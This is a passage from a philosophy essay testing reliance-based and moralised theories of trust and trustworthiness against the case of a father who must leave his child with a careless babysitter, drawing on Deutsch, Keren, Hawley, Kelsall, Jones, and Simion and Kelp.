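The numbered argument appeals to trustworthiness, but the critic could have stopped at step 3. If it is already clear that the father does not trust the careless sitter, the simple reliance account faces a problem, and the critic need not ask whether trusting her would be rational or whether she would deserve it.

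Someone may accept one of these objections without the other. People do trust the untrustworthy, as the widow trusted her thieving adviser, so one could grant that the father trusts the sitter and still object to calling her trustworthy. A defender who rejects step 5 avoids the more alarming conclusion, that the sitter is trustworthy, but he still has to explain why a father who expects his child to be neglected counts as trusting the sitter.

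The simpler objection seems the stronger of the two, because it needs only the description of the case and a judgement about what the word "trust" covers. It also has some weak support from outside philosophy. Cofta reports a finding by Kao and colleagues (2001) that patients who could choose their primary care physician generally expressed more trust than patients who could not. If trust were reliance on one's best option, having fewer options should make the definition easier to satisfy, yet the patients without a choice generally expressed less trust. However, patients who choose may pick doctors who suit them better, and a patient who reports little trust may be reporting little confidence, which the simple account does not require.

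Other cases of low confidence raise a similar problem for theories of trust. The philosopher J. Adam Carter describes a dilemma about therapeutic trust, such as that of parents who lend their car to an unreliable teenage son. Either a theory requires too much optimism to count this as trust, or its defenders weaken it until it fits, and it may become very thin. The simple reliance account is thin enough to include the parents, but for the same reason it includes the father who relies on the careless sitter. A defender who wants to include the parents but not the father needs to find a difference between them. One candidate is that the parents hope lending the car will improve their son, whereas the father has no such hope for the sitter.

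Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes only the simple reliance account, not Hardin's, Hawley's or Bennett's. To get from step 8 to a moralised account, the critic would have to show that the element missing from the father's attitude to the sitter is moral. Donati makes a related complaint that theories of trust in artificial agents risk an "overly broad" definition that covers relationships with no moral dimension. Her examples are driverless cars and weapons, and she doesn't discuss trust that people place because they have no one better to rely on.

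### Deutsch's baby-sitter and trust as despair

Decades earlier, the psychologist Morton Deutsch used the ordinary example of a mother and a baby-sitter in *Trust and suspicion* (1958) to show what is at stake in trust. A mother who leaves her child with a sitter gains a pleasant evening if all goes well, but if it goes badly, the harm to the child is far worse than the evening was good. Deutsch defined trust as expecting an event and acting on that expectation while believing that one stands to lose more if wrong than to gain if right.

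This definition has no moral condition, but it doesn't imply that the father trusts the careless sitter, because it requires him to *expect* good care. At 0.85 he presumably does, at 0.6 it is less clear, and at 0.4 he doesn't, however badly he needs to go out.

In 1962 Deutsch gave a definition of a "trusting choice" that leaves out the expectation. Someone makes such a choice if he takes a path that may turn out well or badly, sees that the result depends on another person, and thinks that the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. This is closer to the simple reliance account. But if we measure gains and losses against staying at home, as Coleman does, the last condition implies that enough necessity prevents trust, which is the opposite of what the critic complains about. When staying at home means a loss of 200, the father gains 300 if the sitter does well and loses 800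 if she fails, so he makes a trusting choice. When it means a loss of 500, he gains 600 or loses 500, so he does not. The choice stops being a trusting one when the loss from staying at home reaches 450. Deutsch may instead have meant harm and benefit compared with an ordinary evening, and then the condition is met however large that loss is.

Deutsch's later list of reasons for making a trusting choice suggests that he did want to include necessity. In *The Resolution of Conflict* (1973) he discussed the story of the lady and the tiger, in which a king makes his daughter's suitor open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful woman behind the other. The princess points to a door, and the suitor opens it at once. Deutsch's possible reasons for this included confidence in the princess, faith in the gods, fear of looking like a coward, a taste for gambling, and a wish for the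 tiger. They also included despair, since the suitor will certainly die if he stays where he is and is therefore better off opening either door.

The father who hires the careless sitter to save his job chooses out of despair in Deutsch's sense, while the father with the good sitter has confidence. The father who found a stranger's number on a noticeboard is harder to classify. He takes a risk, as Deutsch's gambler does, but the gambler is attracted by a prize much larger than the possible loss, and the father has no such prize in view. Of these kinds of trust, Deutsch concentrated on confidence. He treated despair as one explanation of why people make a trusting choice, and that explanation implies nothing about whether the princess deserves to be trusted. His list therefore gives some support to step 3 but none to step 6.

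Deutsch also had a rule for when people will make a trusting choice. It resembles Coleman's but adds a constant, K, a "security level" that varies from person to person. The expected gain must exceed the expected loss by more than K. If staying at home costs the father 200, his expected gain from hiring the stranger is 0.85 × 300 = 255 and his expected loss is 0.15 × 800 = 120, so he hires her only if K is below 135. A more cautious father with the same opinion of her stays at home and loses the money. So necessity need not lead everyone to the same choice, though a large enough cost of staying at home would lead the cautious father to hire her too.

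Deutsch also hypothesised that people who had made a trusting choice would look for evidence in its favour afterwards, and would look harder if the choice had been difficult. This complicates the assumption that the father's opinion of the sitter stays fixed, because a father who had to use a stranger may come home and decide that she seemed lovely. It could also explain why people who had no choice later talk as if they had trusted, which Cofta takes as a reason to include such cases in a theory of trust. If they are partly persuading themselves, what they say afterwards is poor evidence of their attitude at the time.

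Cofta's own theory comes very close to step 1. It is a mathematical model meant for computer simulations, in which a trustor compares the risk of trusting each available trustee with the risk of trusting nobody, and chooses the option with the lowest risk. The model sets no minimum level of trustworthiness. In one of his examples, the trustor faces a risk of 0.34 alone, 0.23 with a trustee whose trustworthiness is 0.8, and 0.27 with one whose trustworthiness is 0.7. He chooses the better trustee, but if that trustee were unavailable, he would choose the other, because 0.27 is lower than 0.34, and under the model this would also be trust.

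Cofta considers the complaint that someone in this position is merely resigned. He answers that the trustor could always refuse and accept the consequences, and that his trust is genuine because the trustee can hurt him. This doesn't quite meet the complaint, because anyone who relies on something can be hurt when it fails, and the father is just as exposed if he is resigned. But Cofta is open about using "trust" as a label for outward behaviour, and he doesn't claim this is the only correct use.

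Cofta also never takes step 5. In his model, a trustee's trustworthiness is a separate number, the trustor's estimate of the chance that she will do what he needs, and choosing her does not raise it. In one of his cases, a patient learns that only one surgeon can perform his operation and trusts that surgeon, perhaps only because of the surgeon's excellent bedside manner. The operation succeeds, and the patient feels that his trust was fully warranted. On Cofta's account, the patient did trust the surgeon, but neither the lack of other surgeons nor the good result made the surgeon trustworthy.

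## First reply: the parent relies on the sitter without trusting her

Someone who wants a theory of trust without a moral condition can agree with the critic about the careless sitter and still reject step 1 of the argument. She then has to say what non-moral element of trust the father's attitude lacks.

Circumstances can force a person to rely on someone, but trust involves willingness, as Faulkner (2017) observes in *The Problem of Trust*. A woman who leaves her closed diary where her partner will see it trusts him not to read it, whereas locking it in a desk would be a precaution against him. "Willing" must mean more than "voluntary" here, since nobody makes the father hire the careless sitter. Faulkner means that the trustor is optimistic about the other person and her motives, and so takes no precautions. He also treats calling an action trustworthy as a "quasi-moral" evaluation, which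 a non-moralist will want to drop. Without that evaluation, his account still suggests that the father lacks confidence in the sitter or is unwilling to forgo precautions. The father might also lack the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes.

### Confidence

The father gives the careless sitter a 0.6 chance of looking after his child well and the good sitter a 0.97 chance. If trust requires confidence, he trusts the good sitter and not the careless one, which is the verdict most people want. Whether he trusts the stranger, at 0.85, depends on how much confidence trust requires.

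The confidence that trust requires can't be whatever amount makes hiring the sitter sensible. Under Coleman's rule, that amount falls to about 0.455 when the father would lose his job by staying at home, so with a confidence of 0.6 he would count as trusting the careless sitter. The threshold therefore has to stay the same when his alternatives change. A theory can also do without a threshold. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi defends what she calls a purist's notion of trust, on which one person trusts another to do something only to the extent that she "trustingly believes" the other will do it. On this view, the father's trust in the careless sitter is weak at best, and the threat to his job doesn't strengthen it.

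The usual counterexample is therapeutic trust. In *Trust and Belief*, Keren discusses parents who leave their daughter in charge of the house, hoping to make her more responsible. He argues that if they expect her to respond to their trust, they already believe she is somewhat trustworthy. If they have grave doubts about her, they may only be acting as if they trusted her. By the same reasoning, the father may trust the careless sitter a little, since there are presumably people he wouldn't leave his child with even to save his job.

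Frost-Arnold (2014) raises a different challenge in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, arguing that trust need not involve belief. It is enough to accept that someone will do something, which means using that as a premise in one's practical reasoning. Her examples include "coping trust", which people adopt to simplify their planning. A father with nobody else to call might trust the sitter in this way, treating it as settled that she will manage and planning his shift around it despite his doubts.

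If coping trust is trust, this father trusts the careless sitter and the reply fails for him. To keep the reply, the non-moralist has to say he is only acting as if he trusted her. Frost-Arnold denies that her account confuses trust with pretending to trust, but acceptance is very close to reliance in Holton's sense, which also involves building a supposition into one's plans. So anyone who thinks the father obviously doesn't trust the careless sitter has a reason to think trust requires more than acceptance.

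### The telephone

Trust also seems to involve more than confidence. Suppose two mothers hire the same stranger on different evenings because nobody else is free, and both think there is a 0.85 chance that she will give good care. One phones every ten minutes to check that everything is all right, while the other switches off her phone and watches a play. They rely on the sitter equally and are equally confident in her, but it is natural to say that only the second mother trusts her.

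On Nguyen's account, the first mother is like someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes, who puts her weight on the ground but tests every step. Nguyen would say she distrusts the sitter because she is actively questioning her. He also allows for a neutral state he calls non-trust. A mother in this state might go an hour without thinking about the sitter, but she would not be disposed to resist the question if it occurred to her. A mother who trusts the sitter does have that disposition, and she can keep it even if she occasionally asks. The second mother could hear a fire engine going towards her street and ring home once without losing her general disposition to leave the matter alone.

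Switching off her phone does not by itself prove that the mother trusts the sitter, since she may have done it because the theatre told her to, or because she couldn't bear to hear bad news. Keren deals with such cases by looking at her reasons. He borrows the idea of a preemptive reason, a reason against acting on certain other reasons, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Keren's view, someone who trusts a sitter believes she is trustworthy, sees her trustworthiness as a reason not to act on the reasons for taking precautions, and responds accordingly. He imagines a parent who has heard little Johnny crying and dismisses the worry on the grounds that they can trust Sarah, the sitter, and so should watch the show.

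For the mother to trust the sitter, her reason for not taking precautions has to come from a belief about the sitter. In another of Keren's examples, a captain orders his sergeant to act as if he trusted Private Smith. The sergeant takes no precautions against Smith and has a good reason not to, but that reason is the order. Similarly, if the first mother's husband makes her promise not to ring home on their anniversary, she may keep the promise all evening without trusting the sitter any more than before.

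Keren's account also helps explain trust placed out of necessity, because people who have no choice but to rely on someone often have no way to check on them. A father on a night shift, for example, may take no precautions only because he has to leave his phone in a locker. Keren holds that someone in this position can still be trusting if he would be willing to forgo precautions when he could take them. The father with the careless sitter would presumably ring her at every break if he could, so he doesn't trust her, whereas the father with the good sitter might not even think of ringing.

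Keren counts goodwill as part of being trustworthy, along with competence and responsiveness to the trustor's dependence, so a non-moralist can't adopt his account unchanged. But he says that the point about precautions could be combined with various theories of trust. A belief that the sitter is competent and will keep her commitment seems a good enough reason not to keep ringing her.

### Monitoring and precautions

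Philosophers often hold that monitoring someone is incompatible with trusting her. In a line that Keren quotes, Baier called trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy. In 1988, the economist Partha Dasgupta also contrasted trust with monitoring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home, but then secretly follows in a second car to make sure. The person following no longer seems to trust the driver, because trusting someone means accepting a risk, and he is trying to avoid that risk.

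Keren concludes from such cases that trust isn't simply a belief, a feeling of optimism or Holton's participant stance. If it were, a person could trust someone while taking every possible precaution against him, which Keren thinks is impossible. He describes a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till but first turns on the security camera to monitor him. Keren says the owner doesn't really trust the employee, even if she believes he is trustworthy and uses the camera just as a precaution.

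Monitoring can also make the trustee less reliable. Some people take more care when they know that someone is counting on them, and a sitter who gets six calls an hour may conclude that the mother expects her to fail, and so take less care. Keren uses this effect to explain why inspecting well-founded trust can destroy it, since the trustor can foresee that showing doubt may discourage the other person. But a hidden camera would not have this effect, so the case against hidden cameras must rest on the trustor's attitude.

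Not everyone accepts the incompatibility. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that Mayer and colleagues' theory of trust explicitly separates trust from monitoring. Some precautions also seem compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust him. It suggests that this is because insurance limits the damage if he fails, while following him is meant to make failure less likely. On this view, a parent can trust the sitter while leaving her a list of emergency numbers, but not while filming her with a hidden camera. A neighbour with a spare key is harder to classify, because she could both limit the damage and keep an eye on the sitter.

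High stakes create a more serious difficulty. On the figures used earlier, the difference between good care and failed care is 1,100, and the good sitter fails with a chance of 0.03. If a single call would catch one failure in three early enough to put things right, it is worth

0.03 × 1/3 × 1,100 = 11,

which may well be more than the bother of making it. The father has every confidence in this sitter and would choose her over ten others. If one sensible phone call shows that he doesn't trust her, hardly any parent trusts a sitter. Keren can answer that trust comes in degrees and that the call shows only that the father's trust is less than complete. That is a reasonable answer, but it turns a ban on monitoring into a matter of how much monitoring, and why.

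On Keren's own account, the reason for a call matters. A parent who rings only to thank the sitter shows no lack of trust, he says, because she isn't ringing to guard against a risk. He also says the shop owner may record her employee to train new staff. A parent who trusts the sitter but checks out of habit is a harder case, because she isn't thanking anyone and, as far as she knows, isn't guarding against anything.

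We can learn more about the parent's attitude from what she would do if nobody answered. Suppose she has rung home at eight o'clock every evening for years, whoever was with the child. If she gets no answer and goes back to her dinner unconcerned, the call was a ritual, and we can't infer anything about her trust from it. If she heads home, the call was a precaution, even if she made it without thinking, just as a driver who glances in the mirror from habit is still checking for traffic. Even then, it would be odd to conclude that she distrusts this sitter, because she would have done the same with the child's grandmother.

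Checking therefore seems to count against trust mainly when doubts about the particular person prompt it. Keren would disagree, since his shop owner has no such doubts, but his verdict on her is less obvious than it would be if she had installed the camera because the new employee looked shifty. It is safer for the non-moralist to treat monitoring as evidence of a lack of confidence, which allows that some parents are both confident and careful.

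This disagreement hardly affects the case of the father with the careless sitter, because he fails all three conditions that trust might require. He isn't confident, he can't stop wondering what is happening at home, and he would take any precaution he could.

### Kant's neighbours

A moralist can object that these conditions turn trust into prediction. Baier used the example of Kant's neighbours because they seem only to have relied on him to take his walk on time. Yet they meet all three conditions, so on this account it seems that they trusted him. They were confident that he would take his walk, they presumably set their clocks by him without question, and we can suppose that they took no precautions in case he overslept. Baier's goodwill condition explains the difference, since the neighbours counted only on what she calls "dependable habits" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*,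 2025).

The objection doesn't undermine the reply about the babysitter. To show that the father doesn't trust the careless sitter, the non-moralist needs only one *necessary* condition for trust that he doesn't meet. Kant's neighbours show that confidence isn't *sufficient* for trust, but it could still be necessary. A complete non-moralist theory would, however, have to address their case.

Hardin answers that the neighbours could trust Kant to take his walk only if he had their interests at heart when he decided to take it. Faulkner, who quotes this answer, adds that Kant did not walk in response to the neighbours' dependence on him, and they did not think that he did. On Hardin's theory, the missing concern for their interests need not be moral, because Kant might have considered those interests merely to stay on good terms with them.

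Hawley would say that Kant had no commitment to walk past at a particular time. In a similar example of hers, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets someone else eat the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but doesn't trust her to bring lunch. If the two enjoy eating together, discuss the next day's menu and say how much they look forward to it, the colleague may acquire a commitment, and then going hungry could reasonably feel like a betrayal. The sitter has a commitment because she agreed to look after the child. A theory that requires both commitment and confidence therefore gives the expected result for the good sitter, the careless sitter and Kant. A moralist may suspect that commitment reintroduces morality, but Hawley used the example of the two armed strangers in the desert to distinguish commitment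 from moral obligation.

The non-moralist can also accept that the neighbours trusted Kant, in a thin sense. Faulkner's predictive trust would cover them, and so would Nguyen's account. Nguyen describes following someone through treacherous terrain and stepping wherever they step. He says the follower can trust the person in front completely, even if that person doesn't know anyone is behind. If this is trust, it is hard to deny that Kant's neighbours trusted him when they set their clocks by him. They would have no right to complain if he stayed in bed, but on this view trust need not bring such a right. A theory like this does need something else to explain the feelings that failed trust often arouses. Kearns makes this criticism of the unquestioning attitude, which he thinks cannot explain them by itself.

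Hardin's and Hawley's answers fit Baier's example better, while the thin answer fits Nguyen's. All of them still imply that the father with the careless sitter doesn't trust her, provided Hawley's theory includes the confidence condition that her definition leaves out.

### Trust without reliance

The reply has so far assumed that trust is reliance plus something else, and that the father has the reliance but not the rest. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, argues that trust doesn't require reliance at all. He starts with a case much like Ethel and her plants. Sarah has two equally dependable friends, Tom and Anna, and trusts them both. She asks Tom to look after her cat only because he lives on her street. In another version, Anna is Sarah's mortal enemy but adores cats, and Sarah is sure that Anna would look after this one as well as Tom would. Sarah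 then trusts Anna only as a cat sitter.

Kelsall therefore distinguishes trust from trusting reliance, which is roughly what Hawley calls trust. On his account, to *trust* someone is to believe that she would keep a commitment if one relied on her to keep it. Each can occur without the other. In one example, Susan has cheated on her partner Sam, who wants to save the relationship. He seriously doubts that she will be faithful, but deliberately doesn't check up on her. Kelsall says that Sam relies on her trustingly but doesn't yet trust her. Kelsall cites studies in which people who stayed with unfaithful partners gave reasons such as keeping the family together, and described their urges to monitor their partners as a measure of how little they trusted them.

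The father with the careless sitter resembles Sam. He relies on her to keep a commitment for reasons that have nothing to do with whether she will keep it, and he doesn't believe that she will. So Kelsall's theory supports the verdict that he doesn't trust her. It also implies that losing his other sitters can change whom he relies on but not whom he trusts. He can trust all ten sitters who were busy that evening, including any he has never hired.

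Kelsall also holds that a person can justifiably feel betrayed when trusting reliance fails, whether or not there was trust behind it. So if the careless sitter spent the evening on the phone while the child played on the stairs, the father could justifiably feel betrayed without having trusted her. This answers a critic who might take his justified feeling of betrayal as proof that he had trusted her. But feelings of betrayal were the main evidence that trust is more than reliance. If they don't indicate trust, the example of the vase and the shelf no longer shows what trust is.

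Philip Pettit and Onora O'Neill argue that strict regulation excludes trust. Kelsall replies that it excludes only trusting reliance. In his example, a regulator must treat three organisations alike and imposes tight rules on all of them because one is untrustworthy. It can still trust the other two, since it believes that they would keep their commitments without the rules. Similarly, a mother whose insurer demands a camera in the nursery would trust the sitter if she believed that the sitter would do just as well unwatched, but not if she thought that only the camera kept the sitter off her phone.

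Kelsall's theory is less convincing about a parent leaving her first baby for the first time. She has known the sitter for years and believes the sitter will do everything right, but she spends the evening staring at her phone. She trusts the sitter completely on Kelsall's definition. Nguyen would compare her to a beginner halfway up a cliff who knows the rope will hold but can't stop thinking about it. He would say that she has every reason to trust the sitter but can't yet do so.

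## Second reply: being chosen does not make the sitter trustworthy

Someone who still thinks the father trusts the careless sitter can at least deny that she is trustworthy. They can reject step 5 of the argument, which infers "she is trustworthy" from "it is rational to trust her", and keep the simple reliance account.

Gambetta comes close to accepting that being chosen makes the sitter trustworthy. Karen Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* (2012) quotes his view that when we call someone trustworthy, we mean that he is likely enough to do something beneficial to us, or at least not harmful. The probability must be "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". How high that is depends on our alternatives. When the father's job is at risk, a chance of 0.6 is high enough for him to consider hiring the careless sitter, so by this definition she is trustworthy,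 but she would stop being so if his employer gave him the night off. The reply therefore needs an account on which her trustworthiness does not depend on his alternatives.

### Obligations and being counted on

Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, analyse trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, adopt this account. They hold that someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. The disposition is stronger the more likely she is, in suitable conditions, to do the task when she is obliged to. Hardly anyone reaches the maximum, so trustworthiness comes in degrees, according to how close a person gets. Suppose George usually washes the dishes when he ought to, but not during the Eurovision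 final or when he has nearly finished a book. Ann also neglects them for Eurovision but not for a book, so she is more trustworthy than George with the dishes.

To count as trustworthy outright, a person must pass a threshold that the context sets. Ann and George need a stronger disposition if they wash dishes for a restaurant than if they are teenagers washing them for their parents. Simion and Kelp (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that when we call George a trustworthy babysitter, the context first determines which tasks are relevant, such as watching and feeding the children, and then how strong his disposition must be for each.

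The obligations need not be moral. Simion and Willard-Kyle allow that a professional thief can be trustworthy in fulfilling contracts for illicit goods, so a non-moralist can use the account. They also hold that nobody can be trustworthy with respect to a task, except trivially, without an obligation to do it. The sitter's agreement with the father gives her that obligation, but it doesn't give her the disposition to meet it. Her obligation and disposition are the same whether the father would otherwise miss a film or lose a day's pay.

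Under Jones's definition, a trustworthy sitter must be competent and ready to treat the father's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Jones explains that such a reason is not easily outweighed, though it need not override every other reason. If a trustworthy sitter fails, she has an excuse, such as a medical emergency of her own. She must be able to recognise that the father is depending on her, but she need not think about it all evening, since much trustworthy behaviour is routine. People who seldom notice such dependence neglect what others are counting on them to do, and those who notice it too readily tend to meddle.

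The good sitter is trustworthy on both accounts, at least if there is nothing odd about her motives. She nearly always does what the job requires, and she does it because the family is counting on her. Both accounts treat trustworthiness as a disposition, so she was just as trustworthy on evenings when the father called someone else.

The careless sitter falls well short of any threshold that people would normally use for childcare. On Jones's account, she is not competent if she doesn't realise what can happen to a toddler alone in a garden. If she does realise it but takes the phone call anyway, she gives too little weight to the fact that the parents are counting on her. Jones calls people "almost trustworthy" when they recognise this reason but don't give it enough weight, and thinks that removing a competing consideration may be enough to make them trustworthy. So the father might improve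 matters by asking the sitter to leave her phone in the hall, but he could ask this even if ten other sitters were free.

The father's figure of 0.85 for the stranger from the noticeboard reflects what he knows about sitters in general, not the strength of her disposition. Perhaps 85 in every 100 sitters almost never fail and the other 15 almost always do, in which case no sitter has a disposition of strength 0.85. Hiring her doesn't determine which group she belongs to.

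### The best available and the good enough

"She is the most trustworthy sitter available" is easy to confuse with "she is a trustworthy sitter". The first claim ranks her against whoever else is free, so it can become true because a better sitter falls ill. If nobody else is free, she is trivially both the most and the least trustworthy sitter available. The second claim compares her with a standard, so its truth doesn't depend on who else is free.

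The most trustworthy sitter available may not even be the father's best option. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. They think it is fine to prefer that nursery, although both are equally trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, they would call it more trustworthy, because they count serving very healthy meals among the norms for nurseries. A sitter can likewise be the best option because she is cheap or lives next door. Neither makes her more trustworthy, so being the best option does not make a sitter trustworthy.

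Simion and Kelp say that the practical interests of the people who call someone trustworthy help to determine the threshold for trustworthiness. Their example concerns which tasks matter to those people. A doctor's patients care about different parts of her work than people with a stake in the hospital do. This doesn't imply that anyone should accept worse work when other doctors are busy. So the example doesn't show that the threat to the father's job lowers the threshold far enough for him to truly say that the careless sitter is trustworthy.

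How people talk also suggests that need doesn't lower the threshold. The father might say to a friend at work, "I had to leave him with her, even though she isn't trustworthy." That sounds true, even though he says it when his need is greatest. It would be false if the threshold had dropped to the point where hiring her made sense. Even if the threshold did move, that would affect only whether the father could truly call her "trustworthy". The strength of her disposition, and so her *degree* of trustworthiness, would stay the same.

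### Rational trust in an untrustworthy person

Kelp and Simion imagine a jokester who surrounds an impeccably trustworthy person with misleading evidence that she is completely untrustworthy. If she were a babysitter, the jokester might post forged complaints on every website that local parents use. They conclude that nobody may permissibly trust her, although she is trustworthy, just as a belief can be true without being justified.

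The example shows that trustworthiness does not make trust permissible, but step 5 infers trustworthiness from rational trust, so the example does not count against it. A defender of the simple reliance account also can't accept the example as it stands. If a father's need were great enough, hiring the slandered sitter would be his best option despite the complaints, and on the simple account he would then be trusting her rationally.

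The reply requires a case of rational trust in someone untrustworthy. The widow's trust in her thieving adviser would be such a case if he had skilfully forged his references. Simion and Willard-Kyle make the same point about the victim of a well-executed con, who may be entitled to trust someone who isn't trustworthy. Similarly, a justified belief can be false.

A critic could object that the father in the original case, unlike the victim of a con, knows that the sitter is careless. But hiring her is rational for him because of what he would lose by staying at home, which is a fact about his job and could change without any change in her. If step 5 were true and trustworthiness did not depend on the trustor's options, then on the simple account a sitter would be trustworthy for everyone as soon as one parent was desperate enough for hiring her to be rational. Almost anyone would then count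 as trustworthy, since some parent might have to choose between a careless sitter and leaving a baby alone in a burning house. So anyone who thinks that trustworthiness is independent of the trustor's options should reject step 5.

Simion and Kelp do write that rational trust "requires trustworthiness", which looks very much like step 5. Taken literally, this conflicts with what Simion says about the con victim in her paper with Willard-Kyle. Simion and Kelp then add that in paradigmatically good cases, the trustor's trust matches the trustee's trustworthiness. This second claim is more plausible, and it allows for rational trust that falls short of the ideal.

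Jones raises a difficulty for combining this reply with the simple account. She argues that trust is a fitting response to trustworthiness, as fear is to danger. A fitting response need not be a justified one, and she leaves open whether people can be justified in trusting the untrustworthy. But she thinks a thin account of trust cannot be combined with a thick account of trustworthiness. If trusting the sitter only means relying on her as one's best option, it is hard to see how trust could be a response to her sense of being counted on.

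The defender can avoid the mismatch by pairing reliance with reliability. A sitter is reliable if she tends to do the job, whatever her motive, and that doesn't depend on who else is free either. So he can still reject step 5, but he then has to count some people as trustworthy whom most of us would not.

### Good behaviour from fear

Suppose a sexist employer treats the women on his staff fairly only because he fears legal sanctions, and a babysitter puts her phone away only because there is a camera in the nursery. Both are reliable as long as the threat lasts, but it seems wrong to call either of them trustworthy. The critic will say that they lack a moral motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Potter treats trustworthiness as a virtue, which means others can count on a trustworthy person "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". Neither the employer nor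 the sitter meets that condition.

Some philosophers would accept that fear can be enough for trustworthiness. According to the same encyclopedia, Walker includes "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives compatible with trustworthiness. Hawley holds that people are trustworthy in a specific respect if they act in line with their commitment, whatever their motive. This seems reasonable if the women are only counting on the employer to pay them on time. It is harder to accept if they are also counting on him to take their ideas seriously when no lawyer could prove that he hadn't.

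A theory based on dispositions can also exclude the sitter without mentioning her motive. Simion and Willard-Kyle describe another George, who agrees to look after a dog and does so only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure of it. They say he isn't trustworthy when it comes to looking after the dog, even though the dog is fine. The camera plays the same role for the sitter as the parents do for George. If she would neglect the child on an ordinary evening without a camera, her disposition to meet her obligations is weak.

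But this answer fails if the fear never goes away. A sitter who believes every nursery has a hidden camera will behave well in every house, and the employer may be just as afraid of the law wherever he works. On Kelp and Simion's account, which requires no particular motive, both can then be highly trustworthy. One could argue that the employer is obliged to respect his staff as well as treat them fairly, and that he doesn't respect them. That may be right, but it makes his trustworthiness depend on his attitudes after all.

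Jones can exclude both of them, however persistent their fear is. A frightened person keeps careful track of what others expect of her, but only to learn what she must do to avoid punishment. Jones tests this by imagining that the person still fears someone in general but believes there will be no retaliation this time. The person would then take no notice of being counted on. If the frightened sitter learned that the camera had broken, she would go back to her phone, whereas a conscientious sitter, to whom the camera never mattered, would carry on as before.

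Jones's account does this without a moral condition. She denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, because its demands can conflict. A spy who is trustworthy to a liberation army has to let down the enemy, who is also counting on him. She also allows that a person's responsiveness can have many motives. But she objects that Gambetta's definition lumps together people who act from fear, habit, vanity and goodwill, so knowing that someone meets it neither explains her behaviour nor helps us make people more trustworthy. This is a little harsh, since a parent may well want to know whether a sitter is likely to do the job, whatever her motive. But the motive also matters in practice, because it helps to predict what the sitter will do when the camera breaks.

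A drawback of Jones's view is that it also excludes pure self-interest. She discusses Hardin's example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they had any arrangement. For Jones, this shows that he never treated the officer's dependence as a reason. Suppose that a student has babysat superbly for two years only because she wants more bookings, and that tonight is her last evening before she moves away. Jones would have to say that she was never trustworthy. Many parents would find this surprising, although they might also doubt that they could rely on her tonight, when she has no more bookings to gain.

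A trustworthy person can also act because of a threat on a particular occasion. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, argues that trust fully succeeds only if the good result comes from the trustee's trustworthiness. If a trustworthy borrower repays a loan only because somebody threatens him, the lender gets her money, but her trust doesn't fully succeed. The father's trust in a good sitter can therefore fully succeed even if she works under a camera, provided that she behaves well because she is trustworthy and not because of the camera.

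### Trusted as what?

Most people would be more troubled to learn that a friend acts only from self-interest than that a plumber does. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, uses such differences to defend theories that require no particular motive for trust. He argues that when we trust someone to do something, we almost always trust her *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger. The task determines what competence she needs, and the role determines what motive she needs, if any.

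In one of Kelsall's examples, John tells Charlie a secret, believing Charlie is a close friend. Charlie dislikes John but keeps the secret because John is rich and well connected. According to Kelsall, Charlie isn't trustworthy as a friend, because friends are supposed to act out of goodwill. By contrast, a beggar can trust a devout Christian who has vowed to help him, even if she feels no goodwill towards him and would act only from religious duty. He trusts her as a Christian, and that role requires a different motive.

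On this view, the sexist employer may be trustworthy as a payer of wages, but not as a mentor or friend. Staff who trusted him as a mentor or friend have good reason to feel deceived. The case of the sitter on camera is harder, because it isn't obvious what a babysitter's role requires. An agency might ask only that its sitters follow the rules, and then the watched sitter could be trustworthy as an agency worker. But parents who ask the child's godmother to babysit expect her to care about the child, and they would be upset to learn that she was only performing for the camera.

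Dracula's servant Renfield obeys out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall supposes that these motives can never fail. Van Helsing acts out of friendship but might, in very unlikely circumstances, desert his friends. Kelsall accepts the awkward consequence that Renfield is more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend, although he thinks that a friend's trustworthiness is of a richer kind. He adds that goodwill usually lasts better in practice, because Dracula has to keep Renfield frightened and hopeful. The father with the camera must likewise keep it working and make sure that the sitter knows it is on.

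A critic may suspect that Kelsall has only moved the moral condition from trust to the role, and for friendship he more or less has. He would answer that trusting Charlie with a secret requires Charlie to be able to keep secrets, yet nobody thinks a general theory of trust should mention secrets. Likewise, if a role like the godmother's requires love for the child, that is a fact about the role rather than about trust. This seems fair, but it means we can't tell which sitters are trustworthy from a non-moralised theory of trust alone.

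Necessity can also change which role the father asks the sitter to fill. If his child is already asleep, he may decide he only needs an adult in the house who would ring him if there were a fire. The careless sitter might well be trustworthy in that smaller role. But she would be just as trustworthy in it if he had ten other sitters to choose from, and he would have no reason in either case to call her a trustworthy babysitter.

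## Whether a moral condition gives the right verdict

The critic says that the father's attitude to the careless sitter lacks something. A defender of a moralised account has to add that the missing thing is moral. If so, the moral condition should explain why the father trusts the good sitter but not the careless one.

### Goodwill

Baier mentions a necessity case of her own, in which parents who used to trust their children to day-care centres may still have no choice about leaving them there, "but now we do it with suspicion and anxiety". If parents suspect the staff of ill will, they no longer count on the staff's goodwill. Baier's account therefore gives the verdict the critic wants, that these parents don't trust the staff, however badly they need the places.

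The careless sitter is a harder case, because she may be devoted to the child. The father fears that a long phone call will distract her, not that she is malicious. Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected. This definition seems to fit the father, so on it he trusts the careless sitter after all.

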